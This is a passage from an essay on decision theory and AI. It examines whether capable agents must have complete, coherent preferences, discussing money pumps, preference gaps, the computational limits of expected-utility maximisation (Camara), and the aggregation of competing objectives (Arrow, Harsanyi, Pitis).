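The agent can reason backwards from the fourth offer, where it might keep the painting or pay $1 for the piano. Refusing the third offer could leave it with the piano and $1 less, and could not leave it with anything it prefers to getting the piano for free. By the precaution principle, it would accept the third offer. At the second offer, it might then pay $2 to keep the painting or end up with the piano. Refusing the first offer could therefore cost it $2, and could not get it anything it prefers to keeping the painting for $1. So it pays $1 to keep a painting it already owned, when it could have refused every offer and paid nothing.

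Thornley's rule blocks this pump too. An agent that has turned down a free piano at the third offer will not pay $1 for one at the fourth. It can foresee this, so it knows it can safely refuse the first two offers and end up with either the painting or the piano.

Gustafsson's argument therefore depends on *Decision-Tree Separability*, the premise that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. He discusses a close relative of Thornley's rule, on which an agent sticks to its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. He concedes that this rule never makes the agent choose against its preferences, and that it would defeat his argument for completeness if rationality required agents to follow it. But he sees no reason why departing from the plan would be irrational. At the fourth offer, the free piano is no longer available, so caring about it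 is like caring about a sunk cost.

This is somewhat persuasive as an account of what rationality requires, but much weaker as a prediction about AI systems, because an agent may reliably follow a rule that rationality doesn't demand. If the agent knows that it will refuse to pay $1 for the piano, it doesn't need to pay $1 now to protect itself. Gustafsson considers agents that are certain how they will break ties, and replies that his argument makes no assumption about what the agent expects to do. But whether the agent will actually pay depends heavily on what it expects to do.

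He also assumes that preferences are irrational in every situation if they would lead to irrational choices in even one possible situation. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the agent will ever meet such a trader. But someone predicting the effects of training or self-modification can't ignore that question, because a loss that never occurs gives nobody a reason to change the agent.

The failure of the argument for completeness weakens the rest of the case for expected utility. Thornley notes that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms rely on completeness. This is true of the versions that the utility theorem needs, but some weaker conclusions don't depend on it. Gustafsson's money pump against preference cycles doesn't assume completeness, and it works even on agents that foresee every offer. The argument for a weak form of independence doesn't assume completeness either. On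 this form, an agent that prefers A to B must not prefer a lottery with B as a prize to the same lottery with A in its place. So agents with preference gaps still have reason to avoid cycles and this kind of reversal.

Gustafsson removes one worry about completeness, which is that an agent with limited memory can't store a ranking of every pair of options. He thinks it doesn't have to. A calculator doesn't store every sum either, and only needs a method for working out each one when asked. On his account, an agent has a gap in its preferences only if it would fail to rank two options after comparing them.

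### Whether agents would gain by filling their gaps

Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences would do better by its own standards if it committed itself to a more complete set. Wentworth had earlier defended the view that a system could have such gaps without losing anything. Wentworth and Lorell model the agent as two people, John and David, who share a pizza and accept a swap only if both prefer the new topping. Both like cheese least and sausage most, but they disagree about the toppings in between.

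| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| John's utility | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| David's utility | 1 | 2 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so the pair has a preferential gap between anchovy and each of the other two toppings.

Suppose, for illustration, that John and David have a 50% chance of having mushroom and being offered anchovy, and a 50% chance of having anchovy and being offered pepperoni. With their vetoes, they end up with mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time, so John's average utility is 1.5 and David's is 2. If they agree in advance to give up their vetoes, they still end up with anchovy half the time, but with pepperoni instead of mushroom the other half. John's average rises to 2 and David's to 2.5.

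The terms of the agreement have to suit the odds of starting with each topping. If the pair are three times as likely to start with anchovy as with mushroom, David loses by giving up his veto, because his average falls from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell's solution is for the two to make a random draw when they sign the agreement, with a one-in-three chance that David loses his veto. The expected amount of anchovy then stays the same, and both men gain. Whatever the result of the draw, a single utility function fits the pair's new preferences over these three toppings. If David keeps his veto, for instance, anchovy and pepperoni can have the same utility, with mushroom below both.

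The essay argues that the same trick works whenever an agent prefers one option to another and doesn't rank a third against either, the pattern the small-improvement test looks for. But it describes the argument as informal and lists several gaps. John and David think only about the next swap when they trade, yet they plan ahead when they sign the agreement. They also have to agree about which offers are likely, and they gain nothing by deciding how to respond to an offer that has no chance of being made.

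Thornley replied that the loss comes from the vetoes, not the preference gaps. An agent that follows the Caprice Rule and foresees a swap from mushroom to anchovy and then to pepperoni will make at least the first swap without any contract. If it doesn't foresee the second swap, it won't realise it has lost anything, so it has no reason to change its preferences. He accepts that a developer who can see further than the agent might fill the gaps for it, but says this differs from the traditional conclusion, in which the agent itself notices its losses and reforms.

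Wentworth objected that an agent may plan ahead without knowing which offers it will get. Thornley replied that the agent can treat an uncertain future offer as a lottery. Suppose that after swapping A for B, the agent has a 50% chance of being offered A+, which it would accept with probability *p*. Then taking B amounts to choosing a lottery that gives A+ with probability 0.5*p* and B otherwise. The agent can compare this lottery with A, and if it has no preference between them, neither choice is dominated.

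The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In the example with equal odds, an agent that compares whole plans will see that accepting both swaps beats refusing both on both John's and David's utilities. It can then carry out this plan without ever choosing against its preferences, so it needs no binding contract. But its choices will also fit a single ranking, with pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom third. More generally, if an agent has finitely many utility functions, can randomise and fully foresees a finite problem, every undominated plan maximises some weighted sum of those functions. As with the Pareto frontier, this is because mixtures fill in the inward curves.

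Whether the agent's preference gaps survive after it has picked a plan is still disputed. Petersen uses the term *trammelling concern* for the worry that they will gradually close. An agent that has swapped its painting and $10 for a piano will afterwards refuse to swap the piano for the painting alone, so it behaves as if it preferred the piano. Petersen replies that the agent could equally well have chosen a different plan at the start. A mule that can't compare hay with water becomes predictable once it starts walking towards the hay, but its choice of hay was still arbitrary. Wentworth thinks this reply only moves the problem to the first moment, after which the agent acts as if its preferences were complete. His objection matters most to people who want to use preference gaps as a safety feature, since they care about what the agent does after it has chosen.

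Petersen also considers agents that discover new choices over time, and proves that some gaps must remain. The proof sorts the options into classes, where the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. However many new choices turn up, the agent still picks arbitrarily among at least as many options as there are classes. The proof leaves out chance events, and it assumes that if the agent can compare X with Y and Y with Z, it can compare X with Z. Many ordinary gaps break this condition. Our agent can compare the painting alone with the painting and $1 million, and it would presumably rank the painting and $1 million above the piano, but it can't compare the painting alone with the piano. The pizza example also breaks the condition, because John and David can compare every topping with cheese but can't compare all the toppings with each other.

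### When any behaviour maximises some utility function

Even if capable agents do maximise expected utility, we may be unable to infer anything from this about how they will behave. Rohin Shah's point about the twitching robot applies to every agent if the utility function can be defined over complete histories of the world. Any agent maximises a function that gives utility 1 to each history in which the agent acts exactly as it actually would, and 0 to the rest. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, broadly agrees with Shah and has looked for restrictions on outcomes that would give some content to the claim that capable agents maximise expected utility.

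This does not contradict Thornley's claim that no utility function represents an agent with preference gaps, because the two claims are about different things. Thornley fixes a list of outcomes and considers what the agent would choose from every possible pair. Shah and Ngo consider only what the agent actually does, and let the outcomes include every detail of how the agent reached them.

One response is to let utility depend only on the state of the world at a given moment. In Ngo's example, a traveller pays $50 for each leg of a round trip through three cities, which wastes $150 if only location and money count. But the restriction also rules out sensible goals. Someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, and the state of the world in the final year may not show whether this happened. A musician may want to play a whole song, not just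 its last note with a false memory of having played the rest.

The restriction also rules out too little. The traveller comes home a little older and with new memories, so they never return to exactly the same state. An agent that is indifferent between all states can do anything without being inconsistent. And if we don't know what an agent believes, we can explain almost any choice by assuming sufficiently strange beliefs.

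A better restriction groups histories by the features that somebody might care about. Yudkowsky's argument relies on developers, training or the agent itself to remove waste, so we can treat two histories as the same outcome if none of these is likely to distinguish them. Nobody is likely to care which random pattern a robot twitches in, so all such patterns belong to the same outcome, and no utility function can favour the one that occurred. The book and the song still count as goals because people care about them.

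With this restriction, "the agent maximises expected utility" can be false, so it has some content. But that content comes from an assumption about what people care about and what training rewards, not from the utility theorem. Shah accepts that nobody would build an AI system with a bizarre utility function, but says that this is an empirical fact about the people who build them. He and Ngo see little use for coherence arguments in making predictions that rest on such facts. That goes slightly too far, because once we have fixed the outcomes, the arguments can still rule out some combinations of choices, such as paying to go in a circle when only location and money count.

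We have to choose the outcomes before the test. If we watch a traveller make a round trip and only then decide that they like round trips, we have explained the trip but predicted nothing. If we then predict that they will pay for other round trips, and they refuse, the explanation was wrong.

### What would settle the dispute

Another theorem about the four axioms is unlikely to settle whether capable AI systems will have complete preferences. Thornley and Petersen have shown that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid sure losses if it knows its possible choices and follows the right rule. A critic could still show that agents can't follow such a rule in practice. The rule requires an agent to remember what it has turned down and anticipate what it may get later, and a bounded agent has limited memory and foresight. If agents with gaps kept losing resources because they forgot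 or failed to foresee their options, while agents with a single utility function and the same computing power did not, developers would have a reason to remove the gaps.

Researchers could test this by training some agents to have preference gaps and others to have complete preferences, then giving both groups long series of trades, some announced in advance and some not. They would decide beforehand which outcomes count as the same, and measure how much each group loses. They could also repeat the small-improvement test before and after the trades. If an agent reliably chooses A+ over A but still picks arbitrarily between B and either of them, its gap has survived. If it begins to choose B reliably over A, or A+ reliably over B, the gap has started to close. Wentworth and Lorell's argument would gain support if gaps closed mainly in the agents that met many related offers, since those agents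 have the most to gain from a single ranking.

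## The view that consistency can cost more computation than an agent has

The rules that Thornley and Petersen propose protect an agent with preference gaps only if it can compare whole plans in advance. An agent with a single utility function needs the same ability, because it must find the best available plan to maximise expected utility. Modibo Camara (2020) argues in *High-Dimensional Decision Theory* that this search can be too hard for any agent, however good its computers. If a conjecture that most computer scientists accept is true, then for many utility functions no fast method finds the best plan in every case. An agent with such a utility function may do better by its own standards if it breaks the axioms.

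### An insurer with two contracts

Camara's main example is an insurance company that must accept or reject a contract from each of its clients. Suppose a small insurer has wealth of 10, and its utility is the logarithm of its final wealth, so each extra unit is worth less to it than the one before. Next summer is equally likely to be wet or dry. A farmer's contract earns the insurer 5 in a wet summer and costs it 4 in a dry one. An ice-cream seller's contract earns it 5 in a dry summer and costs it 4 in a wet one.

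| Contracts accepted | Final wealth if wet | Final wealth if dry |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 10 |
| Farmer's only | 15 | 6 |
| Ice-cream seller's only | 6 | 15 |
| Both | 11 | 11 |

The sum of two logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so the insurer can rank its options by multiplying the two figures in each row. Accepting either contract alone gives 15 × 6 = 90, rejecting both gives 100, and accepting both gives 121.

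If the insurer judges each contract separately, it rejects both and misses a sure gain of 1. Economists call this *narrow bracketing*, which means making each decision without considering how it combines with the others. Here it leads to a dominated choice, though each rejection is sensible on its own.

With two contracts, the insurer can list all four combinations. With *n* contracts, there are 2ⁿ combinations. A computer checking a billion per second would need 13 days for 50 contracts and more than 36 years for 60.

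As with Pollock's count of weekly plans, the problem isn't necessarily hard just because the list is long. Suppose every payment is a whole number from −4 to 5. The insurer can go through the contracts one at a time and keep a table of the pairs of totals it could have reached so far, one for wet and one for dry. For 50 contracts there are at most 451 possible totals in each state, so the table has at most about 203,000 entries, which an ordinary computer can fill in quickly. But this shortcut works only when there are few states. If the insurer distinguishes 20 possible states of the world, almost every combination of contracts could produce a different set of totals, and the table could be about as long as the full list of combinations.

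### Problems with no known fast method

Computer scientists call a problem *tractable* if a fast algorithm can solve every case of it. "Fast" means that the running time grows at most polynomially with the length of the case's description, for example in proportion to the square or cube of that length. The class P contains the tractable yes-or-no problems. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a fast algorithm can check a proposed solution, even if nobody knows a fast way to find one. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast algorithm for it would give us a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

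Nobody has proved that P ≠ NP, or found a fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem, despite decades of work on hundreds of important ones. Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, cites a 2018 poll in which 88 per cent of theoretical computer scientists said they believed P ≠ NP.

### Which coherent agents can be fast

In Camara's model, an agent faces any number of decisions at once. Each decision offers a few options, and each option pays an amount that depends on the state of the world. The agent can combine the options freely, with no shared budget to complicate the search. Camara then makes three assumptions about its choices:

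- They are coherent, in that they maximise expected utility for some continuous utility function. This function may depend on the whole list of payments, one from each decision, and not only on their total.
- They are tractable.
- They are indifferent to labels, so the agent doesn't mind whether a given payment comes from the first client or the second.

The 2020 paper also assumes that choices are monotone, meaning that the agent always prefers more money to less. The 2021 paper proves the result without this assumption.

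If P ≠ NP, the agent's utility function must be a sum of identical terms, one for each decision:

u(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ)

An agent with this utility function can judge each decision separately and still maximise its expected utility, so it makes exactly the same choices as a narrow bracketer. It is also fast, because it needs only 50 comparisons to decide on 50 contracts.

This is a severe restriction. If the insurer cares only about its total wealth, the sum of terms must be a straight line, so the insurer must be risk-neutral. It would then accept each of our two contracts, which earn 0.5 on average. If the insurer instead has logarithmic utility, no fast algorithm maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth in every case.

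The proof converts a logical puzzle into a set of decisions. In Camara's simplest case, the agent benefits only from the largest payment it receives, like someone who can eat one piece of fruit before the rest spoils. Suppose we want to satisfy as many as possible of three conditions on the statements A, B and C: "A or B", "not A, or B" and "not B, or C". We create three equally likely states, one for each condition, and have the agent choose separately whether each statement is true or false. Each choice pays 1 in every state whose condition it satisfies.

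| Option | "A or B" | "Not A, or B" | "Not B, or C" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A false | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B true | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B false | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C true | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C false | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent gets its fruit in a given state if at least one of its chosen options satisfies that state's condition. To maximise its expected utility, it must satisfy as many conditions as possible. Here it does so by making B and C true. This puzzle is easy, but the general problem, MAX 2-SAT, is NP-hard. An algorithm that quickly found the best choices for every such set of decisions would also solve every MAX 2-SAT puzzle quickly.

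The insurer's utility function needs a more complicated construction, because a second payment in the same state adds value even though one payment already satisfies the condition. Camara splits each state into three and adjusts the payments until expected utility depends only on whether the condition holds. For risk-averse agents like the insurer, the puzzle is to satisfy as few conditions as possible, which is also NP-hard. Some version of this construction works for every label-indifferent utility function except those that are sums of separate terms.

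Many agents do care about labels, since a coat is no substitute for a can of petrol. Camara's 2021 paper covers these agents too, but under a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. We can draw a dot for each decision and a line between two dots if the value of one choice depends on the other. A coherent agent can be fast only if the lines are sparse enough, meaning that the *Hadwiger number* grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions. The Hadwiger number is the size of the largest group of dots, all connected to each other, that we can make by deleting dots and merging connected ones.

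In one of Camara's examples, a person chooses a city to live in and how much to buy of many products, such as petrol and snow boots. The value of each product depends on the city but not on the other products, so the person can plan each purchase separately for each city, then choose the city with the best plan. The Hadwiger number stays at 2 however many products there are. For an insurer that is averse to risk in its total wealth, every contract affects the value of every other, so the Hadwiger number equals the number of contracts.

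### Two popular choices with a dominated total

People bracket narrowly even when they face only two decisions. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked participants to consider two choices together:

1. A is a sure gain of $240. B is a 25% chance to gain $1,000 and a 75% chance to gain nothing.
2. C is a sure loss of $750. D is a 75% chance to lose $1,000 and a 25% chance to lose nothing.

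Most participants (73 per cent) chose A and D, and only 3 per cent chose B and C, even though A and D are worse in total than B and C.

| Combination | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | gain $240 | lose $760 |
| B and C | gain $250 | lose $750 |

When Tversky and Kahneman showed other participants only the totals, every one of them chose the better combination.

Whether the popular choices are coherent depends on how we describe the outcomes. Suppose an outcome is a pair of amounts, one from each decision. A person might value a gain at its square root and a loss at minus its square root, then add the two values. The sure $240 is then worth about 15.5, against 7.9 for the gamble on winning $1,000. The sure loss is worth about −27.4, against −23.7 for the gamble on losing $1,000. This person maximises expected utility by choosing A and D.

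If an outcome is the total change in the person's money, A and D has the same probabilities as B and C but leaves the person $10 worse off in each case, so no utility function that rises with money ranks it higher. Everyone chose B and C when shown the totals, which suggests that people care about how much money they end up with and not which decision it came from, and by that standard choosing A and D is a mistake.

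The insurer's rejections likewise maximise log(10 + x₁) + log(10 + x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the payments from the two clients, but they cost the insurer 1 unit of total wealth. As Camara points out, the utility function that fits a narrow bracketer's choices may treat money from different sources as different goods. The agents that are both fast and coherent under his theorem therefore include some that regularly make dominated choices by the standard they care about.

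Some risk-averse agents lose nothing by bracketing narrowly when gambles are independent. According to Camara, Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker (2009) proved that an agent that cares about its total income and brackets narrowly will sometimes choose a dominated combination of independent gambles unless it has *constant absolute risk aversion*. Such an agent evaluates a gamble the same way however rich the agent is, so the outcome of one independent gamble never changes its view of another. But it can still miss contracts that offset each other, like the farmer's and the ice-cream seller's.

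### When breaking the axioms pays

An agent that can't exactly maximise its own objective can instead exactly maximise an easier utility function, which keeps its choices coherent. Or it can use a rule that gets reasonably close to the best result for its real objective, even if no utility function fits its choices. Camara compares the two options by their *approximation ratio*, the fraction of the best achievable payoff that a rule guarantees in every case.

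Suppose an agent's objective is the square root of its total payment. It faces 98 decisions, and there are 100 equally likely states. Each decision offers two options. The "spread" option pays 1 in a single state, a different one for each decision. The "bunched" option pays 1 in either of two states, which are the same for every decision.

A narrow bracketer always picks the bunched option, because a 2% chance of being paid is better than a 1% chance. It ends up with 98 in two states and nothing in the other 98 states, for an expected payoff of 0.02 × √98, or about 0.20. Picking the bunched option once and the spread option 97 times would have given it 1 in each of 99 states, for an expected payoff of 0.99. With 9,998 decisions and 10,000 states, the narrow bracketer's share of the best payoff falls from a fifth to a fiftieth.

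A different attitude to risk would not help, because every payment is either 0 or 1 and any function *f* with *f*(1) > *f*(0) leads to the same choices. An agent that preferred 0 to 1 would do even worse whenever one of its options paid nothing.

Camara's general theorem covers objectives that do not depend on how the payments are labelled, always rise with each payment, have diminishing returns, and grow slowly enough as payments accumulate. One example is the square root of the total payment. For these objectives, no tractable rule that obeys the expected utility axioms guarantees any fixed fraction of the best payoff as the number of decisions grows. The theorem assumes that no fast algorithm can solve NP-hard problems, even with a moderately long hint prepared for each problem size. This conjecture is somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP.

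The proof centres on the bunched and spread options. A fast, coherent agent that is indifferent to labels must bracket narrowly, so it falls into the trap. If the agent cares about labels, its decisions must still have few connections, so we can find a large set of decisions with no connections to one another. We then set the trap in that set and give the agent only one option in every other decision.

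A simple *greedy rule* does much better. It takes the decisions in order and picks whichever option adds most to the agent's objective, given what it has already picked and assuming all later decisions will pay nothing. In the example with 98 decisions, it starts with the bunched option, which pays in two states instead of one. At the second decision, another bunched payment would raise the payoff in those two states from 1 to √2, a total gain of about 0.83. A spread payment would add 1 in a new state, so the rule picks the spread option from then on. Its payoff is 0.99, the best possible.

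The greedy rule isn't always this successful, but for objectives with diminishing returns it guarantees at least half of the best possible total value. Each greedy pick may lower the best total still achievable, but never by more than the pick itself adds. The losses over all the decisions therefore add up to no more than the greedy rule's own total, so the best plan is worth at most twice as much.

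The greedy rule breaks the axioms because it gives earlier decisions absolute priority over later ones. No continuous utility function fits its choices. An agent can also run a fast, coherent rule alongside the greedy one and use whichever result is better for its objective. This combined rule never does worse than the coherent rule and guarantees at least half of the best payoff. It breaks the axioms too, because it effectively uses different utility functions for different sets of options.

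In Camara's examples, a coherent agent can waste far more than an inconsistent one, and a developer who cared about the objective would have good reason to choose the inconsistent greedy rule. Omohundro and Yudkowsky, by contrast, treat inconsistency as a sign of waste in their exploitation arguments.

But the greedy rule can make dominated choices too. Our insurer would consider the farmer's contract first and reject it, then reject the ice-cream seller's, and so miss the sure gain. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which assumes that payments are never negative and measures the payoff upward from the worst possible outcome. By that measure, an insurer that gets 10 when it could have had 11 has most of what was available.

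The insurer could easily correct this mistake by running the greedy rule on 50 contracts and then checking whether any two rejected contracts would be worth accepting together. There are at most 1,225 such pairs. The insurer still wouldn't be coherent, since it might miss useful groups of three or more, but it would have removed the losses easiest to find. This is close to what Yudkowsky predicts, since he also thinks that perfect coherence takes too much computation. Camara's results count against a stronger claim, that the best possible bounded agent behaves exactly as if it had a utility function.

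### How far the results reach

A common defence of expected utility theory is that agents need only behave *as if* they maximised expected utility, so the difficulty of the calculation doesn't matter. Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018), in *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, reply that an agent whose choices match the solutions to an intractable problem has somehow solved that problem. A coherent agent can run on a lookup table, but someone has to fill in the table, with an entry for every set of decisions the agent might face.

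Bossaerts and colleagues also claim that maximising expected utility is intractable in most situations, but their argument for this is weaker. They note that ten goods form 1,024 bundles, and say that ranking the bundles could take up to 102,247,563 comparisons. That figure is the number of ways to rank ten items when ties are allowed. Comparing every pair of bundles would take only 523,776 comparisons. An agent that values each good separately could also just store ten numbers and, to compare two bundles, add up the values of the goods in each.

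Camara's theorems avoid this mistake because they rule out clever methods as well as exhaustive search, but they concern the worst case. An algorithm counts as too slow if it takes too long on even a few rare problems. Suppose an algorithm finds the best choice within a minute for 99% of problems and takes a year for the rest. An agent could stop it after a minute and, if it hadn't finished, settle for a worse choice. In *Tractable Choice*, Camara accepts that this may be reasonable, but points out that the agent would still be incoherent, since the axioms require the best choice every time. He concludes that we need a more flexible definition of rationality. All of this is compatible with AI systems becoming *nearly* coherent, and a bounded agent may still be able to guarantee something weaker than full consistency.

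The theorems also describe what happens as problems grow, so they imply nothing about an insurer with ten contracts, which can check all 1,024 combinations in an instant. With exhaustive search, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more contracts. The definition of tractable includes algorithms whose running time grows with the hundredth power of the number of decisions, which nobody could use in practice. An agent may therefore fail to be coherent even on problems that Camara counts as tractable.

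His proofs also require agents to face very fine-grained uncertainty, with as many states as the puzzle needs. The 2020 paper leaves open whether the results hold when the number of states is fixed. Our insurer faces only two states, so the example illustrates narrow bracketing but not the hardness theorem, and the table of totals would solve the insurer's problem quickly if the payments were small whole numbers.

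Limits on computation make no observable difference in another setting, the standard model of a consumer who buys goods within a budget. Federico Echenique, Daniel Golovin and Adam Wierman (2011) proved that if a finite record of purchases fits any utility function, it also fits one that the consumer could maximise quickly. Camara calls this surprising, because the consumer's problem looks NP-hard.

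The two results are compatible. Echenique, Golovin and Wierman choose the utility function after seeing a finite list of purchases, and their consumer faces no risk. Camara asks for one rule that makes the best choice from every possible set of risky options. He points out that an agent could satisfy the axioms on any finite list of problems by memorising the best answer to each. So an observer with a finite record of choices can't establish that an agent's limited computation makes it incoherent in general. Developers could make an agent coherent on the decisions it meets most often and let it use faster, less consistent rules for the rest.

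## The view that competing values do not combine into one ranking

An agent with unlimited computation could find the best plan for any single objective, but it would still need a way to combine several. Some philosophers think that competing values do not always combine into a single ranking. If they are right, an AI system that ranks every pair of options misrepresents the values it is supposed to serve.

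### Three objectives and a majority vote

Suppose the delivery robot can plan its day in three ways (the figures are again illustrative).

| Plan | Late parcels | Watt-hours | Near-collisions per 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 600 | 2 |
| Y | 4 | 400 | 3 |
| Z | 6 | 500 | 1 |

Suppose a robot must choose among three plans, which rank from best to worst as X-Y-Z on punctuality, Y-Z-X on energy and Z-X-Y on safety. The robot could prefer whichever plan does better on most objectives. X beats Y on punctuality and safety, Y beats Z on punctuality and energy, and Z beats X on energy and safety. Majority rule therefore gives a cycle, although the ranking on each objective is consistent. A robot that followed this rule would accept a small loss to switch from X to Z, another to switch from Z to Y, and a third to return to X.

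The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority rule. His theorem is about voters, but it applies equally to the objectives of one agent. Suppose there are at least three plans and a finite number of objectives, at least two, and each objective supplies only a ranking. A rule for combining the rankings might have to meet four conditions:

- It gives a complete and transitive overall ranking for every possible combination of rankings.
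- If one plan ranks above another on every objective, it ranks above it overall.
- The overall order of two plans depends only on how each objective orders those two.
- No single objective always decides the overall order whenever it favours one of two plans.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions. Majority rule fails the first. A rule that puts safety first and uses the other objectives only to break ties fails the fourth.

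A points system fails the third condition. Suppose a plan gets 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place, so X, Y and Z tie on 3 points. If roadworks raise Z's near-collisions from 1 to 2.5, Z drops to second on safety and X moves up to first. X now has 4 points and Y still has 3, so the robot prefers X to Y, although neither plan has changed.

The first condition is reasonable even for an agent whose objectives never change, because a robot that serves thousands of addresses will meet plans in many different orders, and its developers want one rule for all of them. If they knew that cyclic patterns like this one would never come up, they could safely use majority rule.

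They can also avoid the theorem's conclusion by using the sizes of the differences between plans as well as their order. Suppose the robot counts 1 point against a plan for each late parcel, 1 for every 100 watt-hours and 1 for each near-collision per 1,000 trips. X then has 10 points against it, Y has 11 and Z has 12. A weighted total can never produce a cycle, because it gives each plan a number. Using the sizes of the differences violates Arrow's third condition as he states it, but the comparison of X with Y still doesn't depend on Z.

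But the robot needs more than a score for each objective. The economist Amartya Sen proved that the impossibility returns if the scores have an arbitrary zero and unit, as utilities do, and points on one scale can't be compared with points on another. The weights supply that comparison, and the result depends on them. If each near-collision counts 4 points instead of 1, the totals become 16, 20 and 15, and Z moves from last place to first.

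### Harsanyi's weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up weighted scores. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, applies his theorem to artificial agents. It has four premises:

- The preferences that belong to each objective are coherent.
- The agent's overall preferences are coherent.
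- If every objective is indifferent between two options, so is the agent. This is *Pareto indifference*.
- All the preferences use the same probabilities.

It follows that the agent's utility function is a weighted sum of the objectives' utility functions, plus a constant:

U = c + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

This example shows why the utilities have to be added. Suppose plan P has a utility of 1 on punctuality and 0 on safety, Q has the reverse, and R has 0.5 on both. A coin toss between P and Q has an expected utility of 0.5 on each objective, the same as R. The third premise therefore requires the robot to be indifferent between R and the coin toss. This means R's overall utility must be halfway between those of P and Q, as it is in a weighted sum. If the robot multiplied the two utilities instead, R would get 0.25 while P, Q and the coin toss would get 0, so the robot would prefer R to the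 coin toss.

Preferring R is not obviously a mistake. Someone may want to be sure that neither objective fails completely, and R guarantees this, whereas one objective always fails completely under the coin toss. A defender of Harsanyi can reply that balance is then a third objective, on which R beats the coin toss, so the third premise no longer applies. The premises are easier to accept if people may add objectives in this way, but the formula then rules out less.

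The theorem also doesn't require a constant exchange rate between minutes and watt-hours, because the agent adds up utilities, and the tenth minute of delay may reduce utility more than the first.

The fourth premise is harder to satisfy for groups than for a single agent. Two people may disagree about the chance of rain, but the robot can use one forecast for all its objectives.

The second premise matters most to the dispute about competing values. Harsanyi assumes that the agent already has complete overall preferences and proves that some weights describe them. He doesn't show where an agent without such preferences would get its weights. Pareto indifference allows zero or negative weights, which Pitis points out lets a group ignore or oppose a sociopath's wishes. Every weight must be positive under the stronger premise that the agent prefers an option whenever it is at least as good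 on every objective and better on at least one. But this premise still doesn't determine how large any weight should be. Even "equal weights" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a scale for each objective's utilities, because multiplying the utilities for energy by ten has the same effect as multiplying the weight on energy by ten.

In practice, engineers often choose the weights. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes how a self-driving car adds up weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use, then takes the path with the best total. Engineers set the weights through test scenarios, and Wang notes that nobody claims they represent a defensible ethical judgement about risk. The philosopher Ruth Chang made a similar complaint about AI design in general in a February 2025 talk. According to Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang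 objected that developers keep adjusting weights until the results are acceptable.

That procedure isn't necessarily arbitrary, since the developers check the weights against their own judgement of particular cases. But it helps only where they have such a judgement. Wang contrasts the car with a study of liver transplants, in which researchers simulated hundreds of policies for deciding how far a donated liver should travel. Sending livers further gives patients in different regions more equal access, but increases transport time and medical risk. The researchers identified the policies that others dominated and left policymakers to choose among the rest. Each policy would rank every patient automatically, so someone had to decide how much regional equality was worth before the policy was used.

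### Weights and consistency over time

Even if someone supplies the weights, the agent may reverse its choices as time passes, because objectives can discount future rewards at different rates.

Suppose an agent gives equal weight to two objectives. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9 on the first objective and by 0.5 on the second. The agent must choose between a reward of 8 on the first and a reward of 10 on the second. If both are available now, it takes the 10. If both are one step away, the first is worth 8 × 0.9 = 7.2 and the second 10 × 0.5 = 5, so the agent plans to take the 8. One step later, it takes the 10 instead, although it has learned nothing new and nobody has tricked it. If it had paid a fee to reserve the 8, that money would be wasted.

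This reversal happens because the agent's effective weights on the two objectives are equal for rewards available now, but 0.9 to 0.5 for rewards one step away. Neither objective alone causes it, because delay reduces all rewards on the same objective by the same factor and so never changes their order.

Such reversals can leave an agent with the worst of its options. In Pitis's example, an agent chooses each day between play, worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work, worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two values.

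| Plan | Value as judged today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then work every day | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same table, so it plays again. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that the problem is general. Suppose the preferences for each objective are coherent and consistent over time, meaning that today's preferences about tomorrow's actions match the preferences held tomorrow. A rule for combining them should give overall preferences with the same two properties, obey Pareto indifference, work for any set of objectives and let every objective affect the result. No rule can do all this if preferences depend only on the agent's present situation. The theorem assumes that the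 agent has at least three policies to compare, none of which is a random mixture of the other two.

The proof combines two requirements. The first, from Harsanyi's theorem, is that the overall value is a weighted sum, with the same weights today and tomorrow. The second, from consistency over time, is that the overall value has a single discount factor. But in the first example, one part of the sum is multiplied by 0.9 at each step and the other by 0.5. The two requirements are compatible only if every objective has the same discount factor.

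An agent can avoid the problem by letting its weights depend on its history. At each step, it multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. One step after making its plan, the agent in the first example has weights of 0.9 and 0.5, so it still values the 8 at 7.2 and the 10 at 5 and keeps to the plan. In the second example, after one day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 2.70, while one more day of play is worth 2.68, so the agent starts work. A bounded agent can use this method because it only has to remember one extra number for each objective.

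The method has another drawback, which Pitis calls a *first-period dictatorship* because the agent's preferences at the first moment determine its choices at every later one. After ten steps, the weight on play is about 0.3 per cent of the weight on work. The agent never plays again, even though it would value a day of play as much as it did at the start.

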